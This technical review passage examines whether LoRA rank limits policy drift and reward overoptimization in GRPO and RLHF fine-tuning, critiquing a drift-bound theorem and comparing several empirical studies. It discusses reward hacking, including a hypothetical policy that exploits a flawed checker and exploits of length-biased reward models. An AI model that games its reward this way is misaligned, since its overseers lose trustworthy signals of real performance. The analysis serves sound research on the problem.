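Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) published the missing run almost three years later, in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They used GRPO to train three small models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They trained each model for 300 steps at six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty. Their adapters covered every linear layer, so frozen feed-forward layers cannot explain these results, though they might explain the LLaMA results.

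Drift grew with rank in all three models. It stayed small at ranks up to 16 and was roughly ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above. Rottman and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified one-layer network, drift has an upper bound that increases with rank.

Removing the penalty made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over the six ranks, accuracy on GSM8K changed by −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.2 for Llama and +1.5 for Gemma. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, no model's average changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing the penalty also shortened training by 7 to 20 minutes per run, or about 5 to 11 percent.

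These averages support dropping the penalty, but they are weaker evidence that low rank had replaced it. If it had, removing the penalty should start to lower accuracy at high ranks, where the policy is less constrained. At rank 128, the accuracies on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model at rank 128 | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 68.0% |
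| Gemma-3-1B | 46.4% | 52.3% |

Only Llama did worse without the penalty, and the difference could easily be noise in single runs. Gemma did much better without it, and its accuracy in those runs rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2 percent at rank 4 to 52.3 percent at rank 128. The runs that drifted furthest gave the most correct answers, so at this stage there was no overoptimization for low rank to curb. A simpler explanation is that 300 steps of GRPO on GSM8K do not need a KL penalty at any of these ranks.

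The four-way comparison on Gemma is the best argument against that explanation. Rottman and colleagues trained the model at rank 16 and with full fine-tuning, each with and without the KL penalty, and averaged the reward over the last 50 steps.

| Gemma-3-1B | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | just below 4 | just below 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 0 |

Here the penalty made a large difference to full fine-tuning and none to LoRA, as one would expect if low rank were a substitute for the penalty. Both LoRA runs also drifted at least ten times less than the corresponding full fine-tuning runs throughout, and rank had a bigger effect on drift than the penalty did.

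The LoRA run was stable without a KL penalty and got more reward than full fine-tuning with one, which is useful for someone who has to fine-tune a small model on one GPU. Rottman and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe the findings as preliminary evidence of stability, not of superiority.

### Collapse is a different failure from reward hacking

The zero in the table is the fully fine-tuned Gemma model's proxy reward. Proxy reward keeps rising in overoptimization, but this model stopped earning reward of any kind, so its training had broken down rather than found a way to exploit the reward.

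Suppose the checker had also accepted any answer ending in a zero. A policy that learned to end its answers in a zero would score close to the maximum while solving few problems. Its reward curve would look like those of the two successful LoRA runs, so distinguishing it from them would require a separate measure of accuracy.

Rottman and colleagues measured accuracy separately for their LoRA policies, which solved about as many problems without the KL penalty as with it. But the reward offered little to exploit. It combined points for a correct answer with points for following the required format, so the main way to cheat would have been to collect format points without doing the mathematics. The absence of collapse on a mostly correct reward suggests that training was stable, but it is weak evidence of how a low-rank policy would behave with a reward model that overrates long answers.

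Even the cause of the collapse is uncertain. The penalty only modestly reduced the drift of the fully fine-tuned model, yet the reward was 3 with it and 0 without it. If the amount of drift had caused the collapse, such a small reduction would probably not have prevented it. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning. They also used only one random seed, so the zero could be the result of a single unlucky run.

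*Structure Over Scale* gives a reason to doubt that the collapse is typical. None of its three full fine-tuning runs collapsed, though they also had no KL penalty. They lasted 674 steps, more than twice as long as the Gemma runs, and used twice the learning rate. Accuracy was 77.3, 77.7 and 64.5 percent, and the seed with the lowest accuracy also did poorly with nearly all the other training methods. Full fine-tuning can clearly avoid collapse without a penalty, but the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the 8-billion-parameter model used here may be sturdier than one with a billion.

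A constant learning rate may also cause collapse. In the same experiments, every method, including LoRA, failed at once when the learning rate was constant. Decaying it over the run fixed the problem.

The LoRA results in *Structure Over Scale* give little support to the idea that low rank keeps training stable. Ranks up to 64 worked and ranks 128 and 256 failed, but full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank at all, also worked. If having fewer directions to move in kept training stable, full fine-tuning should have been the least stable option. At a larger batch size, the high-rank policies stayed near zero accuracy throughout training, so they can't have learned the task and then drifted away.

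### Gold reward at different ranks

A more direct test is to train policies at several ranks against the same reward model and have a separate judge score the results. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) does this with PaLM 2, comparing ranks 1 to 16 with full fine-tuning and using a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. These are the results for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three policy sizes tested.

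| Policy | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Reddit summary win rate | Correct actions on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.5% | 50% | 50% | 77.7% |
| Rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85% | 77.7% |
| Rank 4 | 96.7% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Rank 8 | 97.7% | 58.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| Rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87% | 81.6% |

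If full fine-tuning had been overoptimizing and low rank had prevented it, quality should have improved as rank fell. That happened only for harmlessness, where the differences were small. Full fine-tuning gave the best helpfulness and summaries, also by small margins. On the phone-control task, rank 16 beat full fine-tuning by almost 5 points, but rank 1 ended with the same score it started with, which suggests that so low a rank held back useful learning.

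All of these runs included a KL penalty, so they can't show whether low rank could replace it. They suggest either that low rank adds little protection beyond the penalty or that the penalized policies were not overoptimizing in the first place. Sidahmed and colleagues report results only for the final policies and don't report how far those policies drifted, so their results can't distinguish a policy that had passed its peak from one that had not reached it. They also found that LoRA policies converged in about as many steps as fully fine-tuned ones, which counts against the view that LoRA always learns more slowly.

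Newer work has not filled this gap. *Structure Over Scale*, from November 2026, tests more ranks, from 1 to 256, but it uses a checker for mathematical answers, so most of the training reward measures the same quality as the final test. None of these studies measures how gold reward changes with drift at several ranks under a flawed proxy.

### What LoRA preserves and what it costs

People also use the KL penalty to preserve the abilities a model had before RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that OpenLLaMA-3B got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as training raised its reward. They compared several remedies, including LoRA, early stopping and penalties on the size of the weight changes.

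LoRA and the other remedies all reduced the forgetting, but all of them also lowered the reward somewhat. This is decent evidence that LoRA is similar to early stopping and explicit penalties. It limits both the helpful and the harmful changes that training makes to the model.

The most effective remedy was model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after training. Averaging shrinks the whole weight change but keeps its rank. It gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly every other method, and Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared it with a KL penalty in PPO. For forgetting, making a full-rank update smaller therefore worked better than restricting its rank. However, a method that keeps a model from forgetting how to translate could still fail to stop it from exploiting a reward model.

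### Robots and critics

Outside language models, researchers have made stronger claims for low rank as a regularizer. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A controller that has learned to trot or jump in one simulator performs worse in another simulator or on the physical robot, and further training can make the robot fall. The team froze the original controller, trained a rank-1 adapter with PPO, and added a safety filter that takes over when the robot is about to lose its balance.

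During training, the rank-1 controllers averaged 0 failures when trotting and 2 when jumping, compared with 7.5 and 17.5 for full fine-tuning with the same safety filter. The low-rank controllers' movements also became smoother. Rank 1 recovered the original performance faster than ranks 2, 4 and 8, which did not overtake it even when Daneshmand and colleagues extended training from 75 to 230 minutes.

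This comparison has an advantage over the Gemma experiment because Daneshmand and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA's was ten times higher, so its stability did not come from a lower learning rate. They think low rank filters out destabilizing changes, and say that it "implicitly regularizes the policy".

The robot's task suits this explanation unusually well. The original controller could already walk, and adapting it to the new conditions apparently took a correction simple enough for one direction per layer. The reward also described what the researchers wanted reasonably well. If the reward were flawed, the simplest change that increases it might be the exploit, and a rank-1 update would then be a good way to learn it.

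Work on critics comes closer to the problem of a faulty training signal. A critic is a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring, like the value function in PPO. It often learns by bootstrapping, which means training partly on its own earlier estimates, so errors in those estimates can feed back into training. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether low rank makes a critic less prone to fitting such errors.

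The first experiment used a chain of 15 positions, simple enough to calculate the true value of every action. When critics learned from these true values, full training gave the lowest error and restricting the rank increased it. Other critics learned from unreliable bootstrapped targets, using 500 recorded moves by an agent that acted at random. Among these critics, those with rank 1 had the lowest error against the true values.

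This is perhaps the most encouraging result available for the view that low rank curbs overoptimization, because low rank helped when what the network was trained to match differed from what it was supposed to learn. Zhuang and colleagues then tested larger critics on simulated robots. They froze the random starting weights of the main layers and trained adapters of rank 96 or 128 from scratch. Over five seeds, the low-rank critics led to higher returns than fully trained ones on most tasks. They also generally did better than sparse critics with a similar number of trainable weights, so the benefit wasn't simply due to having fewer weights to train.

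The evidence that this came from less overfitting is mixed. The low-rank critic had the lowest held-out error on only one of the two tasks where this was tested, although it still led to the highest return on the other.

Applying the result to RLHF assumes that a reward model's errors are also hard to fit with a low-rank update. The errors in a critic's targets change as its estimates change, and many probably have no simple pattern, which makes them hard to fit with few directions. A frozen reward model's errors, however, stay the same throughout training. If it scores longer answers higher on almost every prompt, it consistently rewards the policy for writing more, which a low-rank update may learn easily.

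## Whether the rank of an update limits how far a policy can move

Experiments lasting a few hundred steps can't show that a low rank limits drift no matter how long training continues, so that claim needs theoretical support. Rottman and colleagues prove an upper bound, but it gives no useful limit. Even a rank-1 update can make a policy almost always give a response that it hardly ever gave before. Rank instead limits how many unrelated changes an update can make across different prompts.

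### How the theorem gets from weights to drift

Theorem 4.6 of Rottman and colleagues concerns a single-layer network. The weights W + BA map an input x, a list of k numbers, to d raw scores called logits. The sigmoid function converts each logit separately into a probability between 0 and 1. The network learns from correct yes-or-no labels by plain gradient descent, with one example per step and a fixed learning rate η. Training uses no reward and does not sample responses. The initial entries of A and B and the entries of the inputs are random numbers with mean zero and variance one.

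The proof begins with the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, one training step makes these changes:

change in B = −η g xᵀAᵀ, change in A = −η Bᵀg xᵀ.

Each matrix changes in proportion to the other, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The proof uses the operator norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. Inputs have length about √k, and G is an upper limit on the gradient. The sum of the two norms therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + η√k G per step.

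The next stage turns weight changes into logit changes. Write A₀ and B₀ for the starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB for their total changes after t steps. Ignoring terms of order η², the logits of a new input x change by B₀ΔA x + ΔB A₀x. The proof shows that no single logit changes by more than

μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖).

A sigmoid output's log-probability changes by no more than its logit does. If no log-probability changes by more than μ, the drift is at most μ × exp(μ). Putting in the typical norms of random matrices, about √r + √k for A₀ and √d + √r for B₀, gives the final result, which holds with high probability:

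drift ≤ S × exp(S), where S = C(2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k G t (1 + η√k G)ᵗ.

Rottman and colleagues think the √r in μ is key to the mechanism. In their view, a low-rank update stays within a small subspace, and the change in the logits scales with the rank of that subspace.

### Testing the bound

An upper bound guarantees low drift only where the bound itself is low. A high-rank policy's drift could lie anywhere below the bound, so the bound's increase with rank is not evidence that drift also increases. The bound also grows without limit as the number of training steps t increases, so even if the proof were sound, it would not give a fixed limit on drift for training of any length.

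The √r in μ is unnecessary. To bound the length of ΔA x, the proof switches from the operator norm to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), which for a rank-r matrix is at most √r times the operator norm. But the operator norm already gives ‖ΔA x‖ ≤ ‖ΔA‖ ‖x‖ by definition, and this bound is tighter because it has no √r. The proof's last lines drop the factor √(rk) without explanation. The tighter bound justifies dropping √r but not √k, so S in the final formula is too small by a factor of √k, or about 45 when k is 2,048.

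The remaining dependence on rank comes from the random starting matrices. Standard LoRA, which *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) also analyses, starts B at zero. In the theorem, B₀A₀ is not zero, so the "reference" is the original model plus a random change. With 2,048 inputs and rank 4, that change would typically shift each logit by about 90 before training began, erasing what the model had learned.

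The formula also underestimates how much drift grows with rank. If d and k are both 2,048, (2√r + √d + √k)² rises from about 8,930 at rank 4 to 12,800 at rank 128, an increase of 43 percent, while the measured drift rose about tenfold. The exponential in the bound could turn a 43 percent increase into a tenfold one only if the bound at rank 4 were already about 400 nats, but the measured drift at that rank was well below one nat.

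With the learning rate and number of steps from the experiments, and G set to 1, the bound at rank 4 is larger still, more than 10²⁸⁴ nats. By the same reasoning, full fine-tuning of this layer changes the logits by at most ηGkt, or about 3.1, which limits drift to 66 nats. The argument thus gives full fine-tuning a far stricter limit than it gives rank-4 LoRA, mainly because the theorem's starting matrices are so large. It can't explain why the LoRA policies drifted less than the fully fine-tuned ones.

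Drift might rise with rank in this network for a simpler reason. The first training step on B changes the logits of a new input by an amount proportional to A₀ᵀA₀, which averages r times the identity matrix, so the average change is proportional to r. However, this depends on the scaling. Under LoRA's usual factor of α/r, the average change is proportional to α²/r, which shrinks as rank rises if α is fixed. The AdamW optimizer used in the experiments rescales each weight's step, which changes the relationship again. Rottman and colleagues do not report α, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured increase came from rank and how much from larger effective steps.

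The paper acknowledges most of the differences between its theorem and real training. It calls the theorem a heuristic motivation and notes that in a deep model, small changes in early layers can compound into a much larger change in the output. Language models also use a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, instead of separate sigmoids. The bound becomes uninformative once a policy has moved far, which is when overoptimization matters. These caveats are fair, but they treat the √r as a sound insight from a simple model, and it isn't sound even in that model.

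### A large rank-1 update and a small full-rank one

A single layer is also enough to show that low rank does not keep drift low. Suppose its input for one prompt is a vector x of length 1, and its outputs are the logits of whole responses, which a softmax converts into probabilities. Adding sx to the row of weights for one response is a rank-1 update. It raises that response's logit by s on this prompt and leaves the other logits unchanged. In a LoRA adapter, A would be x written as a row, and B would be a column with s in that response's position and zeros elsewhere.

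If the response had a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, the effect is as follows.

| Rise in logit | New probability | Drift on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 nats |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 nats |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.4 nats |

All three updates have rank 1. Raising the logit further moves the drift towards a limit of 6.9 nats, which depends on the response's starting probability, not on the rank.

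An update that adds 0.01 to every diagonal weight of a square matrix has full rank, but its operator norm is only 0.01, so it changes the logits of any input of length 1 by a vector of length 0.01. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the derivative of the softmax maps any change in the logits to a vector at most half as long. Integrating this derivative along the path from the old logits to the new ones shows that drift is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change. For this update, the bound is 0.000025 nats. The rank-1 update that raised a logit by 10 caused over 250,000 times as much drift.

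The rank-1 update was much larger, but low rank can produce more drift on a prompt even when two updates are the same size. If the square matrix has 2,048 rows, the full-rank update has a Frobenius norm of 0.01 × √2,048, or 0.45, spread over 2,048 directions. A rank-1 update with the same norm puts all of it into one direction and can raise one response's logit by 0.45. If that response started with a probability of one half, the drift is 0.025 nats, about a thousand times the full-rank update's limit.

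The same rank-1 update does nothing to an input perpendicular to x, so its average effect over many prompts could be much smaller. For inputs of length 1 in random directions, the average squared change in the logits is the update's squared Frobenius norm divided by the input dimension k, whatever the rank. But real prompts do not produce random inputs, and training aligns the update with directions that matter for those prompts. Both low-rank and high-rank updates can therefore have much more effect than this average.

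### Size and direction

For small changes to a whole network, a standard formula relates drift to the weights. Let δ be the list of all weight changes. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the approximation

KL(changed policy ‖ original policy) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one draws responses from the original policy, takes the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the outer product of each gradient with itself. The right-hand side is thus half the average squared change in log-probability, to first order. Drift is small if the weight changes barely change the log-probabilities of the policy's usual responses.

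In the formula, drift grows with the square of the update's size, so doubling every weight change quadruples the drift. Drift also depends on the update's direction, through F. Raising a logit by 0.1 causes a drift of about 0.00125 nats if the response has a probability of one half, and about 0.000005 nats if its probability is 0.001. Both changes can come from rank-1 updates of the same size, yet the first causes 250 times as much drift. Rank does not appear in the formula. Whether the matrices in δ have rank 1 or full rank, the result depends only on their entries and F.

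The approximation can fail badly for large changes. In the example with a starting probability of 0.001, it predicts a drift of 0.0005 nats for a logit rise of 1, when the true value is 0.001. For a rise of 5 it predicts 0.012 nats instead of 0.51, and for a rise of 10 it predicts 0.05 instead of 6.4. The local formula explains why a small update is safe, but it can't show that a policy is safe once it has moved a long way.

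*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in the opposite direction, to bound the change in the weights given the drift. If a single training step causes a drift of at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction that the step uses, the norm of the weight change is at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ measures curvature and is unrelated to the μ in the theorem of Rottman and colleagues. With K = 0.01 and μ = 1, the norm is at most about 0.14. A limit on drift therefore restricts the size of a step, more tightly where the policy is more sensitive, but does not restrict its rank.

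Real training runs are consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after full fine-tuning with DPO, GRPO and related methods. In the GRPO-trained DeepSeek Math 7B, 68.5 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged, but the average rank of the weight changes was 99.4 percent of the maximum. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, the figures were 81.4 and 99.8 percent. The number of unchanged weights partly reflects rounding, since Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparently unchanged weights did change when they raised the learning rate. A direction counts toward the rank however little the weights move along it, so tiny, scattered changes can give a matrix full rank.

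Altering a trained update can separate the effect of its rank from that of its size. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix's change, the rank-1 part, and scales it up to the norm of the whole change. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, report that models altered this way reason about as well as the fully trained ones. Without the scaling, the rank-1 part would be too small to have an effect, and because its direction and rank are the same in both cases, size alone accounts for the difference.

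The enlarged rank-1 updates were also harder on other abilities, as these scores for one model from Ye and colleagues show.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, full update | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| Rank-1 part at the same norm | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

If the starting point was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as seems likely, the full-rank update lost less than a point on each test, while the rank-1 update of the same size lost three to five. In the other three models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the rank-1 update also scored about 4 points lower on safety than the full update. These results are consistent with a policy moving further when the whole size of an update is put into one direction per matrix. But Ye and colleagues extracted the rank-1 updates after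 full training and did not measure drift, so a LoRA adapter trained at rank 1 could behave better.

Another experiment kept the rank fixed and varied where the adapter started. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, which builds its starting adapter from the strongest directions of the original weights. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 200 steps at ranks 8, 32 and 64. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. Adapters of the same rank can therefore differ considerably in stability. The difference in starting directions is a plausible explanation, but PiSSA's adapter also starts with larger entries, which may make its effective steps larger.

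### What low-rank adapters can express

The case for a rank ceiling is even weaker in deep models. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) examines what rank adapters need to turn one network into another exactly, starting with a chain of linear layers, which together act as a single matrix. If each of L layers has a rank-R adapter, the change in the combined matrix can have a rank of up to R × L. Thirty-two layers with rank-8 adapters can therefore produce a change of rank 256. Under mild conditions, the best adapters bring the combined matrix as close to the target as any change of rank R × L could.

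The result also holds for networks with simple nonlinear steps between layers. Zeng and Lee assign several layers of the frozen network to each layer of the target, and use large bias terms to keep the nonlinear steps from interfering. The adapted network can then match the target exactly if the rank is at least the network's width divided by the number of frozen layers per target layer. For a network 2,048 wide and 32 layers deep, rank 256 is enough to reproduce any four-layer network of the same width. This works even if the frozen weights are random, but it requires training the biases too, which ordinary LoRA often leaves fixed.

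Updates with a rank of about half the embedding size are enough to turn a frozen transformer into any other transformer of the same size. The embedding size is the length of the vector that represents each token, so a rank of about 1,024 would be enough for vectors of 2,048 numbers. The proof leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have. A much lower rank can be enough if the frozen and target models are already similar.

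Rank 8 is far below these general thresholds, so a rank-8 adapter can't exactly reproduce some policies. But the error depends on the parts of the required change that the adapter has to leave out, and if those parts are small, the adapter can come very close. A policy that has learned to exploit a reward model is probably much nearer to its reference policy than an arbitrary transformer is, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a rank-8 adapter can't reach it.

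These results concern only which adapters exist. Gradient descent might not find them, and a reward might not favour them. In small simulations with a width of 16 and two frozen layers per target layer, adapters trained by gradient descent reached nearly zero error at about rank 8, as the theory predicts. For the nonlinear networks, they also had lower error at small ranks than the adapters constructed in the proof, which suggests the ranks required by the theory are often higher than necessary.

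### Different changes for different prompts

In one layer, the rank of an update limits how many independent directions the logits can change in across prompts. A rank-1 update changes the logits by the same vector on every prompt, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt, so it can raise the logit of one response on thousands of prompts by different amounts. Raising only that response's logit on one prompt and only a different response's logit on another takes rank 2, because the two changes point in different directions. Making a separate change of this kind on each of 100 prompts takes rank 100. A behaviour that raises the reward in the same way on every prompt needs few directions, which matters for whether low rank favours simple shortcuts.

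Even this limit applies only to exact changes, and a large enough update can get around much of it. Two directions are enough to make a different response dominant on each of eight prompts, provided that the prompts' inputs are perpendicular. A can map the prompts to eight evenly spaced points on a circle, and B can raise each response's logit most at the point for its own prompt. If that logit rises by 34, the logits of the responses assigned to the two neighbouring points rise by 24. Eight responses that each started with a probability of 0.001 would then exceed 99.9 percent on their own prompts, with a drift of about 6.9 nats on each prompt. Doing the same for 1,000 prompts would require logits to rise by about 500,000, which real training is unlikely to approach. Capping drift across many different prompts would therefore require limiting both the rank and the size of the update.

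Jang and colleagues give a more general account of how rank relates to the number of training examples. They assume that the weights change so little that the network's outputs respond to them almost linearly. Fitting N examples with K outputs each then means setting K × N numbers. They prove that, if full fine-tuning has a best solution, there is one whose rank r satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ K × N.

With 32 examples and two outputs per example, the right-hand side is 64, so a solution of rank 10 or less exists. With 10,000 outputs in total, rank 140 is always enough. The required rank grows only with the square root of the amount of data, and it may be much lower when many examples call for similar changes. Jang and colleagues leave open how low the rank can be before the update fails to fit the data.

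A low rank may therefore make it harder to fit the peculiarities of individual training prompts. Ye and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and, every ten steps, replaced the accumulated weight change with its rank-1 part. Training reward was clearly lower than in ordinary runs, but accuracy on new puzzles was only slightly lower. They conclude that the discarded directions mainly helped the policy fit its training set. That would be a benefit, but a different one from resisting a flawed reward, because a reward model's bias towards long answers applies to new prompts too. The replacements also interrupted training, which may explain some of the lost reward.

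Rank can also affect how quickly training reaches a solution, even when the rank is high enough to express it. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a linearized language model on six classification tasks, using 32 examples each. LoRA and full fine-tuning converged to the same training loss, but LoRA took longer at lower ranks. Their theory guarantees that above a certain rank there are essentially no false minima where training can get stuck, but it doesn't bound the number of steps needed. They suspect that a low rank creates flat regions in the loss, where gradient descent is slow.

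## The case that low rank only slows the drift

Another interpretation of the evidence is that LoRA appears to resist overoptimization mostly because it learns more slowly, which makes a policy look safer when methods are compared after a fixed number of steps. The best support for this is that LoRA usually learned about as fast as full fine-tuning when researchers chose the learning rate separately for each method.

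### Two speeds on one curve

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with the formula R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the drift. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.72. Suppose that d grows by 0.1 per step under full fine-tuning and 0.02 per step under LoRA, and that both policies follow this curve exactly.

Both policies reach a peak gold reward of 1.36 and later fall to 0.62, but the LoRA policy does so more slowly. The fully fine-tuned policy peaks at step 27 and falls to 0.62 by step 60, while the LoRA policy peaks at step 136 and falls to 0.62 by step 300. At step 60, full fine-tuning has reached d = 6, while LoRA has reached only d = 1.2 and has a gold reward of 1.09. Anyone who ended the experiment then would miss LoRA's later decline and would probably conclude that it prevents overoptimization.

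A real limit on drift would at first look the same as slower drift. If low rank kept d from exceeding 2, gold reward would rise to 1.31 and stay there, but the first 100 steps would match the slow run exactly.

Drift is the square of d, so a fivefold difference in speed becomes a 25-fold difference in drift, or 36 nats compared with 1.44 at step 60. If d grows steadily, about a threefold difference in speed would be enough to produce the roughly tenfold differences in drift that Rottman and colleagues measured.

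### What a rank-1 adapter can learn

Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using the best result from a range of learning rates for each setup. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the measurements. With Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, training progressed almost identically for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks. The LoRA policies also developed the same behaviours, such as backtracking and checking their work, and their responses grew longer.

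Hugging Face's guide to Thinking Machines' results reports replicating them with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps, rank-1 LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning in training reward, using a learning rate ten times higher.

Thinking Machines had expected this result because reinforcement learning supplies little information. The update for each response is the advantage multiplied by a direction that depends only on the policy and the response, so only the advantage carries information about the reward. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however long the response is. A right-or-wrong reward therefore supplies about one bit per response.

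Counting one bit per response, the MATH run supplied about 320,000 bits, from about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each. The adapter would then have room for nearly 20 times as much information as the run supplied. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received only about 5.3 million bits from its training responses, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

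The same count applies to a flawed reward. A checker that accepts some wrong answers still supplies about one bit per response. A reward model's scores are more finely graded, but even a thousand distinguishable levels would supply only about ten bits. At the scale of the MATH run, that would be 3.2 million bits, still within the estimated capacity of a rank-1 adapter, so it is hard to argue that a small adapter has no room for an exploit. However, the policy will not necessarily learn one, and Thinking Machines did not test a reward with known loopholes. It also did not report drift, so its LoRA policies may have reached the same accuracy with less drift.

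Supervised fine-tuning supplies much more information, because the policy learns from every token of an example answer. In the supervised experiments, the lower ranks did run out of capacity. Their loss (the error that training minimizes) at first fell as fast as at high ranks, then more slowly, and the slowdown came earlier at lower ranks. Thinking Machines describes the effect as lower training efficiency, "rather than the loss reaching a distinct floor". This is good evidence that an adapter too small for its task can keep learning, but it comes from a single pass through supervised data and might not hold for much longer runs.

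Longer training may weaken whatever restraint LoRA provides early on. Drift was still rising when Sun and colleagues stopped their runs. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* examines a related quantity, the stable rank of the adapted weights, which measures how many directions the weights use, with stronger directions counting more. Accuracy was high while the stable rank stayed close to the original model's, and declined once the stable rank passed a threshold. The departure from the original model grew with continued training. The paper credits LoRA's early success to an implicit low-rank bias that keeps updates small, so it isn't an argument against low-rank regularization. But if that restraint fades with further training, low rank mostly delays the drift.

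### Equal learning rates favour LoRA

Researchers often compare LoRA with full fine-tuning unfairly by giving both the same learning rate. Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. The ratio was similar in its reinforcement learning experiments. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also recommends a learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA, based on supervised training.

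For runs of under about 100 steps, Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that the best ratio of LoRA's learning rate to that of full fine-tuning is closer to 15. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. As B grows, changes to A matter more, and the same learning rate moves the policy further. A short experiment therefore measures LoRA during the period when it moves the policy most slowly.

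Rottman and colleagues used the same learning rate for rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning. Suppose that LoRA's best learning rate is ten times that of full fine-tuning, that both methods move a policy equally far per step at their best rates, and that movement is proportional to the rate. At equal rates, LoRA would then move the policy a tenth as far. For small movements, drift grows with the square of the distance, so LoRA's drift would be about 100 times lower at any given step. The measured gap was at least tenfold, so the learning rate alone could account for it. This estimate is rough because the best learning rates for accuracy don't necessarily produce equal movement.

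Low rank can still improve stability when the comparison is fair. In Daneshmand and colleagues' robot experiments, rank-1 controllers were more stable even though they had the higher learning rate.

### The scaling factor changes speed with rank

Comparisons between different ranks have a similar problem, because LoRA multiplies BA by a scaling factor. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces. With the Adam optimizer, each piece has the same expected size at every rank after the first training step, so the expected sum is proportional to r. The usual factor, α/r, cancels this growth if α is fixed. Thinking Machines used a fixed α of 32, and the early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that its researchers worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank.

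Other researchers let α depend on rank. According to *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), the conventional choice is α = r, and Biderman and colleagues used α = 2r. With either choice, α/r is the same at every rank, so the first step grows in proportion to rank. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) derives a third rule, α/√r, as the only scaling that keeps adapters stable as the rank becomes very large. Under that rule, Thinking Machines' argument implies that the first step grows with the square root of the rank. This table gives the expected size of the first step relative to rank 4.

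| Scaling rule | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α/r with α fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α/√r with α fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 |
| α/r with α proportional to r | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

When α is proportional to rank, the first step at rank 64 is four times as large as at rank 16, which would mean about 16 times as much drift. Rottman and colleagues do not report α. If they raised it with rank, the scaling rule could have caused the whole increase in drift they measured at high ranks. If they kept it fixed, the first steps would have been about equal in size, and rank would be a much better explanation.

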